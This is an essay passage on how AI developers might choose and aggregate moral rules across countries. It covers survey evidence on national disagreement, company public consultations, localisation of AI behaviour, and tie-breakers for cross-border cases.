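It is also hard to tell whether different answers reflect different values. In the survey reported in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British respondents did. The paper suggests that this may reflect communitarian values, lower car ownership in Japan, or worry after recent news about elderly drivers hitting pedestrians. If car ownership is the explanation, the two publics might agree on a general rule and apply it to different circumstances.

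### Disagreement within and between countries

Country averages don't show how much people within a country disagree. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) estimates this for military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan and the United States, about six military uses of AI, ranging from help with planning to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was within them. The use that combined lethal force with full autonomy was the least popular in every country.

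Opinion on military AI may not be typical of moral opinion in general. The 95% also includes careless answers, since a person who misreads a question adds to the disagreement within her country. Even so, the gap between these countries is smaller than one might have expected, given their very different governments and security problems.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) also found wide disagreement within countries over how chatbots should answer everyday requests. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and picked the best of four answers to each. The researchers wrote some answers to reflect traditional or secular values, and others to emphasise self-expression or security. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle,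 but every country had substantial numbers of people with each combination of values. When the researchers gave the same requests to 21 AI models in English, the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, so they fitted only 41% of people's preferences.

National electorates therefore don't match moral communities very well. Someone in Brazil who wants a chatbot to comfort the bereaved by appealing to their faith may agree more on this with a believer in Italy than with her secular neighbour. This is a problem for anyone who defends national votes because each country has its own values. It is less of a problem for Song and Miller, because their arguments rest on shared institutions and mutual trust, and people have more need of institutions such as parliaments when they disagree.

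Countries can make different decisions even when little of the variation in opinion is between countries. In the four-country example, about 5.5% of the variation among adults in A, B and C is between countries, close to the figure for military AI. Yet A chooses to maximise expected choiceworthiness (rule X), while B and C choose to follow the favourite theory (rule Y).

Small differences also add up across many questions. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple statistical model to guess people's countries from their survey answers, using 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The model was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

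This result is compatible with wide disagreement within each country, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that 5% of the variation in answers to a question lies between two equally large countries, and that answers within each country follow a bell curve. Someone who guessed a person's country from their answer would be right about 59% of the time. With 40 such questions, they would be right about 93% of the time if answers to different questions were unrelated within each country.

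The case for national votes therefore depends partly on how many questions are on the ballot. A person's country may be a poor guide to her opinion on a single question, such as a vote between X and Y. A vote on a long list of principles is more like the full survey, where a country's overall pattern of answers may be quite distinctive. In Miller's terms, the right constituency may depend on the scope.

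Country also matters in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which measures how well AI models reproduce the opinions of people across Europe. The models did best for Sweden and worst for Bulgaria, and that gap was larger than the gap between groups on any single social factor. But the gap reflects what the models have learned as well as what people believe, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement.

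The attitudes that divide people over AI rules can differ between countries. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares what Germans and Americans want from the moderation of AI output. Political ideology predicted support for having AI portray the world in an aspirational way in the United States, but not in Germany. Attitudes to free speech predicted people's preferences better in Germany than in the United States. An international alliance of conservatives, or of free-speech supporters, might therefore agree on less than its members expected.

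People also seem to see other countries as more uniform than their own. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants judged how to behave in scenarios set in various countries, and they agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own. The paper links this to earlier findings that people notice more variety within their own group than in others. A foreign developer could easily make the same mistake and assign a country "national values" that many of its residents reject.

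Some apparent differences between countries come from who took part in a study. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) covers 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Two-thirds of the Chinese participants were under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans. Unless researchers adjust for age, comparing the two countries partly means comparing age groups.

### Whom the AI companies consulted

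The companies have also asked the public directly. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The organisers favoured principles that had support across groups with different opinions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a released model.

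The project treated the public of Anthropic's home country as the demos, although people in many other countries use the company's models. Its method also favoured agreement, which is a reasonable way to find principles that few people will resent but tends to remove the divisive questions on which the choice of electorate would matter most.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways of consulting the public. Each team recruited its own participants, asked its own questions and combined the answers in its own way, so the programme had no single demos. OpenAI remained free to decide which methods to develop further.

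Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI in the same year, with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed in small groups which principles should guide chatbots, and filled in questionnaires before and after. The forum sampled each country separately, so it came closest to reflecting the view that national publics should decide, but it covered only four of the many countries where Meta operates. Meta could use the results in its policies and products but did not have to.

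In 2025, OpenAI ran a consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people took part from 19 countries, including Mexico, Kenya, India and Japan. Each participant was shown between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. Participants had to be able to read English but could give their reasons in their own language.

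OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

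The 80% figure is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than it looks. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, chose the requests and supplied the answers that people ranked. It also acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the AI model's rankings. An average could also hide a country where most people disagreed.

OpenAI presents the exercise as part of its mission to benefit all of humanity, so the intended demos was the whole world. In practice, about a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, though people who cannot read English might dispute that.

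One request in the study was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the model to leave out moral and religious commentary, some wanted it to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted it to discuss the drawbacks for women. A woman in a polygynous household in rural Senegal has more at stake in the answer than most panelists, but on a worldwide panel her view would be one among a thousand.

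The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that develops democratic ways of governing AI, runs consultations called Global Dialogues. Each round asks about 1,000 people from dozens of countries about their hopes, fears and experiences of AI. These consultations also treat humanity as the demos, as far as an online sample can represent it. The organisation has worked with companies, and OpenAI publicly introduced it as a collaborator on Democratic Inputs. However, no company has to follow what the participants say.

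| Consultation | Who took part | Nearest answer to the boundary problem | Who decided what to do with the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 American adults | The public of the home state | Anthropic |
| Democratic Inputs | People recruited by ten separate teams | No common answer | OpenAI |
| Community Forum (2023) | About 1,500 people in four countries | The public of each country | Meta |
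| Collective alignment | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Humanity, with many Americans | OpenAI |
| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people in each round, from dozens of countries | Humanity | Any company that chooses to use them |

None of these consultations made special provision for people affected by an AI system they don't use, such as the fishers of D, though some such people may have taken part by chance.

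### How much power the companies gave up

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how far an organisation has handed a decision to a democratic process.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it |
| 2 | Makes a full decision, which takes effect unless the organisation rejects or amends it on grounds or by a procedure fixed in advance |
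| 3 | Makes a decision that the organisation cannot veto |
| 4 | Makes such decisions whenever a set condition arises, without waiting for the organisation to ask |
| 5 | Also controls when and how the public decides |

They place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at level 1. Anthropic's project could have reached level 2 if the company had fixed its criteria for accepting or rejecting the principles beforehand. By the same definitions, OpenAI's 2025 survey also belongs at level 1, because internal reviewers made the final decisions. The Global Dialogues can't rise above level 1 unless a company commits to the results.

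Ovadya and colleagues' scale measures how much power has been transferred. They assess separately how representative, well informed and trusted the process is, so a process can reach a high level without representing the public. For example, they place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, which Meta has to follow, but they note that the board was not designed to represent the public.

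Even that second assessment takes the demos as given. Ovadya and colleagues ask whether participants represent the "constituent population", which the organisers have to choose before they begin. A company could therefore reach level 5 with an entirely American electorate. For a user in Kenya, this might be worse than level 1, because the company could no longer overrule the Americans on her behalf. The choice of electorate matters more as companies hand over more power.

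Ovadya and colleagues say the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision affects third parties, people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort and expense. The first condition resembles the all-affected principle, and the second resembles the test of coercion. These conditions may help a company choose which decisions to share, but they leave open how to choose an electorate when the two principles conflict.

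### Opinions about moral aggregation rules

These studies and consultations asked people about particular dilemmas, answers or principles, but none appears to have asked them to choose a moral aggregation rule.

In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) studied the 51,122 Moral Machine users who had answered all 13 dilemmas in a session. They counted how often each person's choices fitted each of six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting people who cross legally, and treated these counts as the person's credence in each principle. They then gave each principle seats in an imaginary 100-member parliament in proportion to its credence, and compared three voting rules, including the favourite-theory rule and the Borda count, which awards points according to how each member ranks the options. The Borda count seemed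 to work well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the principles.

The users never chose between these voting methods, and their answers to the dilemmas were a poor guide to their credences. A person who cares only about numbers will often save the people who are crossing legally because they happen to be the larger group. Each member of the parliament could also give an option only 1, 0 or −1, so the votes couldn't reflect how serious a wrong was. In the opening farm example, the 90 members for theory 1 would outvote the 10 for theory 2, and the parliament would adopt the crueller method. Y gives the same answer. Only X counts the stakes, and the experiment left them out.

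OpenAI's researchers faced a related problem when they combined the views of participants in the 2025 survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants wrote criteria for a good answer and rated criteria from −10 to 10. To score a model's answer, the researchers multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. If the researchers had added up the ratings instead, the second criterion would have counted eight times as much as the first.

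Hitzig and colleagues say openly that other ways of combining the data would give different scores, and they published the data so that people could try them, but they still chose the formula themselves. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) want powerful AI to follow "the will of humanity". They also accept that someone has to choose how to turn billions of wills into one decision, and they take no firm position on which way is right. A technical choice can decide whose view prevails both when combining people's opinions and when combining moral theories, although the two tasks are different.

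### What the existing evidence can tell us

People's judgments about particular cases do not show which aggregation rule they would choose. Suppose two publics both accept X, but one has a credence of 0.1 that the farm animals matter morally and the other has a credence of 0.02. The first would reject the crueller method, because at a credence of 0.1 its total is −1.1. The second would accept it, because at a credence of 0.02 its total is (0.98 × 1) + (0.02 × −20) = 0.58. The two publics would therefore give opposite answers in a survey about farming, even though they accept the same rule.

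The reverse can also happen. A public that follows Y and has a credence of 0.6 that the animals matter would reject the crueller method, just as the first public did under X. A survey would show that the two publics agree, although they might disagree about another case.

In the surveys, publics often rank options in the same order but differ in how strongly they support them, so unanimity about an aggregation rule would be surprising, whether across countries or within each one. A developer also has reason to expect that if a majority in one country favored X or Y, a large minority there would disagree and many people in other countries would agree. The surveys don't show which countries would choose which rule, or whether their choices would differ at all.

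### A study that would fill the gap

Researchers could test people's attitudes to aggregation rules without first teaching them the theory. They could describe an AI agent that assigns a 90% probability to the view that certain animals do not matter morally and 10% to the view that they do, then ask what the agent should do about a cheaper farming method that harms those animals. Each participant would see two versions of the case, one in which the harm is very grave if the animals matter (−20) and one in which it is mild (−2).

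| Participant's answers | Grave harm | Mild harm | Rule they fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes change the decision | Leave things as they are | Switch to the cheaper method | X |
| The likelier view always wins | Switch | Switch | Y |
| Any real risk of wrongdoing is too much | Leave | Leave | A more cautious rule than either |

Some participants would ignore the agent's credences and answer from their own views about animals, so the researchers would also need cases on other subjects, such as privacy or duties to future people. They could also present the 90% as one moral view to half the participants, and as ten slightly different views with 9% each to the rest. If this changed people's answers, their judgments would have the same weakness as the favourite-theory rule.

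After these cases, the researchers would explain the rules and ask which one an AI system used worldwide should follow. Supporters of X and of Y could each write an explanation, and the researchers could assign these to participants at random to see how much the wording mattered. Participants should also be able to say that the two moral views can't be compared, or that the system should leave such decisions to a person. Without those options, the study would repeat the Moral Machine's mistake of forcing a choice that some people reject.

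The surveys would have to use representative samples of each country's adults, question them in their own languages, and include countries like D where few people use the system. With 1,000 people per country, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. That is enough to tell that a public with 45% support for X prefers Y, but if support were 49.5%, it would take a sample of about 38,000. When the split is that close, it may be impossible to tell from a survey whether two publics disagree.

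Half the participants in each country could then discuss the question in small groups and answer again. If discussion brought the countries' answers closer together, part of the original difference probably came from unfamiliarity with the question. If it moved them further apart, a developer would have stronger grounds for treating the disagreement as real.

Finally, researchers should ask people whether they would accept a rule they had voted against if their own country chose it, and whether they would accept it if all the countries chose it in a joint vote. Two publics that prefer different rules might both accept a joint decision, while two that prefer the same rule might each refuse to let the other choose it for them.

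## Whether one AI system can follow different moral rules in different countries

A company could avoid choosing between publics that disagree by giving each country its own version of the system. In the four-country example, the system would maximise expected choiceworthiness (rule X) in A and follow the favourite theory (rule Y) in B and C. Developers call adapting one AI system to a country's language, law or values "localisation", and they already do it for languages and laws. To localise a moral rule, they would have to know which country's rule applies to a given action and then get the system to follow it.

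### Finding the right country

Lawyers have long argued about which country's law governs a dispute that crosses a border. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, raise the same question about AI systems meant to obey the law. The relevant country could be where the system operates or where its servers are. It could also be the country of the developer, the user, or the people the system's actions affect. Kolt and colleagues also ask who should choose among these, and list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates.

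A system could identify the country from live location data, the user's account details, or a contract that names the country whose law applies, then look up that country's rules in a regularly updated database. But signals about the user's country can conflict. For example, a Kenyan student in Berlin may have a Kenyan phone number, a German internet connection and software that makes her appear to be in Canada. Nationality is even harder to check, as Anthropic found during the US directive of June 2026.

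A model that has not been told the user's country may guess it from the language of the question. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured this in a June 2026 audit. They wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as taxes, labour rights and healthcare, without naming a country (for example, "unemployment insurance and its coverage"). They put each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Mandarin, with three different system prompts (instructions that a model receives before the user's question), and collected 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written an answer, recorded which country's institutions it assumed. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

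Combining the results for all seven models gives these figures:

| System prompt | English questions answered for the United States | Chinese questions answered for China |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful, direct and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Most of the other answers compared several countries or stayed general. All seven models leaned in the same direction under all three conditions, and the language of the question affected the answers more than the developer's country did. When the Chinese models had to give a single answer to an English question, they assumed American institutions 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American models.

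A Mandarin speaker in Manchester who asks about unemployment benefit may get a fluent account of the Chinese system. If a developer chose moral rules by language, the same speaker would get the wrong rule in the same way. She would be less likely to find out, because she can check her benefit entitlement on a government website but has nowhere to check a moral rule.

The prompts were bare phrases, and real users usually give more context. The audit also can't separate the effect of language from the effects of translated wording or hidden instructions that companies may add. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the user's location, or say at the start which country its answer assumes. This is good advice for a chatbot, but an agent making a hundred purchases can't stop to ask about each one.

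### Changing what the system does

The easiest way to vary a system's behavior is to change its instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules at the top. Below them are "system" rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age. It does this through a system message, which the user may never see. Developers' and users' instructions come next. OpenAI could put a country's moral rule into a system message.

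In the audit, a short instruction to give only one answer raised the share of the American models' answers that assumed a single country's institutions from 37% to 76%. But the instruction did not name a country, so the result doesn't show how reliably a model would follow an instruction that did.

Checking whether a model has followed moral rule X is harder than checking whether it has used British spelling. If an agent writes down its credence in each moral theory and each theory's scores, and a separate program does the arithmetic, then switching the agent from X to rule Y means changing one line of code. The model still supplies the numbers, though, and may supply different ones another time. A chatbot that answers in ordinary prose may never do the calculation, so its answers could match X in every test for unrelated reasons.

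A developer can also add a filter, a second program that reads each request or draft answer and blocks whatever is forbidden in that country. Filters work well for banned topics. A filter could also stop a farm's purchasing agent from sending an order to a supplier that uses the crueller method, but to determine whether X forbids the order, it would have to repeat the calculation. Because a filter can only block, it can't produce an action that Y favours but the underlying model never proposes.

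Further training changes the model's tendencies, so it can affect its behavior in situations that no instruction mentions. OpenAI adds a stage of training to an existing model because retraining a whole model for each country would cost too much, according to Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. The added training can, for example, bring out a dialect that was already in the original data.

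Training gives less predictable results than a filter. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully follow its rules. Training can teach unintended behaviour, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A national version would have the same problems and would need separate tests. A model that had learned to apply Y to farming might not apply it to medical confidentiality.

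A country can also have its own model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the ways governments can get one. Training a model from scratch gives a government the most control, including over the model's values, but may be too expensive. Adapting an open model, whose makers have published its internal parameters, costs much less. The government controls the adapted version but usually can't see everything that went into the original training. Paying for access to a foreign company's model is quickest but gives the government the least control.

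Lu and colleagues mention Switzerland's Apertus and Singapore's SEA-LION. SEA-LION supports several Southeast Asian languages, so a "national" model need not serve only one nation. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reports that the UAE's new Arabic model, Jais 3, can transcribe dialects from 19 Arab countries. Any moral assumptions its makers trained into it would also reach people in 18 other countries.

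### OpenAI's global floor

A global floor is the set of rules that a developer applies in every country and that localisation may not change. OpenAI described its own on 6 February 2026 in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a statement of its approach to localisation. According to OpenAI, few countries can build the most advanced models themselves, and governments had been asking for systems they could adapt, not just translations.

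Some of OpenAI's minimum rules apply to every use of its models. The company prohibits using the models for severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and for manipulation, large-scale exclusion or "eroding participation in civic processes". It also promises to protect privacy.

OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added.

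The October 2025 Model Spec bars localisation from overriding its firmer rules "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a government that wants ChatGPT to behave differently has a reason to pass a law rather than make an informal request. Under the same document, OpenAI encourages businesses and other organisations that use its models to follow the consumer commitments but does not require it.

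OpenAI was testing a localised ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated the country's curriculum and teaching methods. It had earlier announced in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it was working with the Estonian government to bring ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, to secondary schools. Estonia is part of a wider programme, OpenAI for Countries, which aims for ten projects with countries or regions in its first phase.

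Schools are an easy case to start with because public authorities already choose what each country's children learn, and a mathematics lesson in Tallinn has little effect on anyone in Lisbon. History lessons are harder because countries can disagree about what happened. Estonia and Russia, for example, give very different accounts of how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. If localisation may change the tone of a lesson but not the balance of facts, someone at OpenAI has to decide the right balance.

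### The version for the United Arab Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that it was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped its output would be consistent with the monarchy's political line.

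The general public in the UAE would still have the ordinary ChatGPT, which would follow Emirati law and tell users when a legal restriction applied. Albergotti imagines a country that prohibits promoting LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message explaining that the request broke the law.

The ordinary version fits OpenAI's policy, because users would at least know that something was missing. The government version is more troubling. If OpenAI treats it as an organisation's own system rather than a consumer product, OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts may not apply. An official who asked about a political dispute might then get the monarchy's view without warning. As with other governments that voters cannot remove, the country's people would not have chosen that view.

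OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organisations signed several agreements on 2 November 2026. *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), a state news agency account carried by Gulf News, describes deals with the government, the state oil company and a state investment fund, and a five-year agreement to spread OpenAI's models through government, business and education. It does not mention a specially tuned ChatGPT. OpenAI's partner in the five-year agreement is Inception42, a G42 subsidiary that also helped develop Jais 3.

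The government project turns official rules into a form that AI systems can read, so they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the project is already in use for food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to a particular rule, and they make the final decision. This is probably the most dependable kind of localisation, because the national rules are in a text that people can read and correct.

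The project's computing takes place in UAE data centres. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* notes that people use "AI sovereignty" for anything from building a national model to keeping data inside the country. Local data centres can help a government protect its data, but the model running in them may have the same values as it would in another country.

### An action that concerns two countries

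Suppose localisation works perfectly, so the system always knows where its user is and follows that country's rule. Two countries can still have a claim in the same case.

A lender in A asks his AI agent to collect a debt from a woman in B. The agent can tell from her messages that she is anxious late at night. It can either send her a truthful message then that plays on her fears, which will probably get her to pay a little sooner (option a), or send an ordinary reminder (option b). The agent has a credence of 0.9 in theory 1, on which true statements are fair whenever they are sent, and 0.1 in theory 2, on which exploiting someone's distress is a grave wrong. With the same scores as in the opening farm example, option a totals −1.1 under X, so the agent sends the ordinary reminder, whereas under Y it sends the late-night message.

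When a user and a person affected by the user's request are in different countries, and the two publics chose different rules, the developer needs a way to decide which rule applies. It could apply the rule of the user's country, the rule of the affected person's country, or whichever rule is stricter. Under the first two options, the result depends on which person is in which country.

| Tie-breaker | Lender in A, debtor in B | Lender in B, debtor in A | Whose public loses |
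|---|---|---|---|
| User's country | Ordinary reminder | Night-time message | The debtor's, both times |
| Affected person's country | Night-time message | Ordinary reminder | The lender's, both times |
| Stricter rule | Ordinary reminder | Ordinary reminder | B's, both times |

Following the user's country is the most practical option, because a developer usually knows more about its users than about the people they deal with. When the lender is in A, the result is also fairly harmless. B's public doesn't get its rule, but the woman is treated more gently than she would have been under that rule. The reverse case is much worse, because a debtor in A receives the messages that her own public voted to prevent, and she has no vote in B. The people of D, which has no users, would never get their rule under this tie-breaker.

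If the agent follows the rules of the affected person's country, it protects the debtor in A. It could also protect people in D if D adopts a rule, even though nobody there uses the system. But a lender in A could then treat people in B in ways that A's rules forbid at home. A's public might object even if B's does not, just as many countries forbid their companies to bribe officials abroad. The agent also has to find out where each affected person is, which is feasible for one debtor but not for everyone who eats fish from a particular sea.

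If the agent follows the stricter rule, A's rule governs all dealings between the two countries, in both directions, although this seems the safest choice because nobody gets a night-time message. The effect grows with the number of countries. Suppose an agent is about to publish something that people in ten countries will read, and each country independently has a 20% chance of having a rule that forbids it. The chance that at least one of them forbids it is about 89%.

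It is also not always clear which rule is stricter. Suppose the agent could cancel the woman's late fee without asking the lender. This is a minor wrong to the lender on theory 1 (−1), but a great good on theory 2, because she is desperate and he will hardly notice the money (+20). With the same credences, the total for cancelling under X is (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × 20) = 1.1, so the agent cancels the fee. Under Y, the agent leaves the fee in place. Y is now stricter about the lender's property, while X is stricter about the duty to help someone in need.

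One could define the stricter rule as the one under which the agent does less. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly makes inaction the default when two of its root rules conflict. This default is sensible when the action might help someone build a weapon. In the case of the fee, however, theory 2 implies that doing nothing harms someone, so a preference for inaction favors theory 1 and now puts the view of B's public ahead of that of A's.

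### Travellers and hired agents

People move between countries, sometimes while an agent is still working for them. Suppose the lender lives in A, starts a month-long debt collection there and flies to B a week later. If the rule depends on where he is, the agent would treat his debtors differently once he arrives in B. If it depends on the country of his account, two people sitting together in B may have agents that follow different rules. The developer could apply the rule of the country where a task begins until the task ends, but then a lender who preferred Y could fly to B for a weekend and start all his collections there.

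An agent in country A may also deal with an agent in country B rather than a person. If a farmer's agent follows rule X and a supplier's agent follows rule Y, both must agree to a purchase. The farmer's agent refuses to buy from a farm that uses the crueller method, so there is no deal. The more cautious rule prevails even though nobody adopted it as a tie-breaker, and B's public has little reason to object because the supplier can sell to somebody else.

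The farmer can get round this by having an agent in B buy the goods and resell them to him. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law already limits when human agents may delegate their duties. A developer could similarly require any hired agent to follow the rule that applies to the person it is ultimately working for. This would work if the hired agent came from the same developer and could tell who that person was, but a rival company's agent might not have this requirement.

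### Open models

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model without going through a company that applies national rules. Albergotti expects people in countries with strict censorship to turn to such models, some of which are becoming small enough to run on a phone. He also thinks dissidents could share versions that produce text questioning authoritarian rulers.

Open models help people escape national rules, whether those rules are good or bad. A lender who wants to frighten his debtors has the strongest reason to leave a system that follows X, so localisation would mainly restrain users who had little wish to misbehave.

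A government can still regulate what people do with a model. Country A could make it illegal to exploit a debtor's distress, whether the lender uses a localised system, an open model or a telephone. Such a law would work even if the model had no rule for moral uncertainty. However, A's legislature would have to identify the wrong beforehand, so X and Y matter most in cases that no legislature has foreseen.

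### Two European judgments on territory

Courts have already had to decide how far one place's rules should reach online. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this twice in 2019, nine days apart. Both cases involved a service used worldwide and a person seeking protection under European law, though neither concerned AI.

Google v CNIL arose after the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to remove certain links from the results for searches on people's names, on every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and CNIL fined it €100,000. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law requires removal throughout the EU, with measures that at least seriously discourage people there from reaching the links, but does not require it worldwide. It noted that many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed or approach it differently.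 But it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal where they think the balance between privacy and freedom of information justifies it.

In Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to take down an insulting post about her. The Court held that EU law on online services does not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as the order respects international law. The order may also cover posts with equivalent content if it is specific enough for Facebook to find them without making an independent assessment.

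Each ruling resembles one of the tie-breakers. After the Google case, someone in Brazil who searches for a French person's name may still find the link, so the user's location decides. After the Facebook case, an Austrian court can protect an Austrian by having content blocked for readers everywhere, so the affected person's country can prevail. The rulings are consistent because the Google ruling mainly concerns what EU law requires, while the Facebook ruling concerns what it permits. The Court did not adopt a general tie-breaker and left much of the decision to national authorities.

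The condition about independent assessment is the most useful part for AI. A company can find and delete copies of a particular post, but an agent deciding whether to frighten a debtor makes a new judgement each time, and X and Y are rules for making that judgement. A court could fairly easily order a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a specific false claim about a named person, but it would find it much harder to write an enforceable order that the system follow B's moral rule whenever its actions affect somebody in B.

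The Google ruling also shows that a territorial limit does not have to be perfect. Someone in Paris may be able to disguise her location and still find the link. For search results, a limit that stops most people prevents most of the harm. It is less effective when a few users can cause most of the harm, as with the single fishing fleet that empties a breeding ground.

### Where separate rules work

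Separate rules work best when the user, the people affected and the authority that chose the rule are all in one country. They can also work when someone abroad is affected, if one country has a widely accepted right to decide the matter. A foreign food exporter may lose money because of Abu Dhabi's permit checks, but few people would deny the UAE's right to decide what food to admit.

| Use of the system | Do separate rules work? | Reason |
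|---|---|---|
| Teaching a national curriculum | Mostly | The effects are largely local, though disputed history causes trouble |
| Checking import permits | Yes | The importing country decides what enters |
| Advising a user about her own life | Yes | Few others are affected, so she could even choose the rule herself |
| Screening local job applicants for a local employer | Yes | All the people involved live under the same legislature |
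| Collecting debts or bargaining abroad | Only with a tie-breaker | Two publics have a claim |
| Publishing to readers in many countries | Poorly | One version has to satisfy all of them, unless the publisher can block it by country |
| Managing fishing in shared waters | No | A's rule determines what is left for D |

The difference does not depend on how much is at stake. A hiring decision within A can change someone's life, but A's rule can govern it without much difficulty. Late-night messages to a debtor abroad matter less but still need a tie-breaker. Better technology would help with some of the failures, for example by locating travellers more accurately. It wouldn't help with D, because everyone can know exactly where the fleet is and still disagree about whose rule it should follow.

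### Who sets the global floor

The developer needs one tie-breaker for all countries, which makes it part of the global floor, because tie-breakers chosen by each country can conflict. Suppose country A chooses the rule of the user's country and country B chooses the rule of the affected person's country. When a lender in A uses the system to pursue a debtor in B, A's tie-breaker selects A's rule and B's selects B's. When the lender is in B and the debtor is in A, A's tie-breaker selects B's rule and B's selects A's, so each country defers to the other. Lawyers call a version of this second problem renvoi.

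Choosing the tie-breaker raises the boundary problem again. Suppose the organisers ask whether the cautious option should prevail in cases like that of the night-time messages. If people who prefer X say yes and people who prefer Y say no, the result again depends on who can vote. A vote among the citizens of A or the system's users would favour caution, but a vote among all the adults of A, B and C would reject it, whether or not those of D were included. Localisation has reduced the number of questions that need a common answer, but it has not settled who should vote on them.

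Even when almost everyone accepts a floor, people can disagree about what it forbids. OpenAI's floor forbids persecution, which few governments would openly defend. In Albergotti's imagined country, where ChatGPT refuses to discuss gay rights, some people would say it was merely obeying the law, and others would say it was taking part in persecution. OpenAI's exception for legal compliance supports the first reading, and its ban on large-scale exclusion may support the second.

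Miller's idea of scope suggests limiting the floor to a few rules, so that outsiders decide as little as possible for each country. This suits a democracy whose people can change their own rules, but it is much less attractive to a dissident whose government wants its chatbot to report her. She has good reason to want a floor that her rulers can't lower, even if foreigners wrote it and she had no vote on it. Whoever decides how many rules the floor contains therefore also decides when a country's own rules are overridden.

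OpenAI makes that decision itself. OpenAI says any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and that dozens have contributed text. Staff from several departments approve the final version. The lender in A, the woman in B and the people of D can all send comments.
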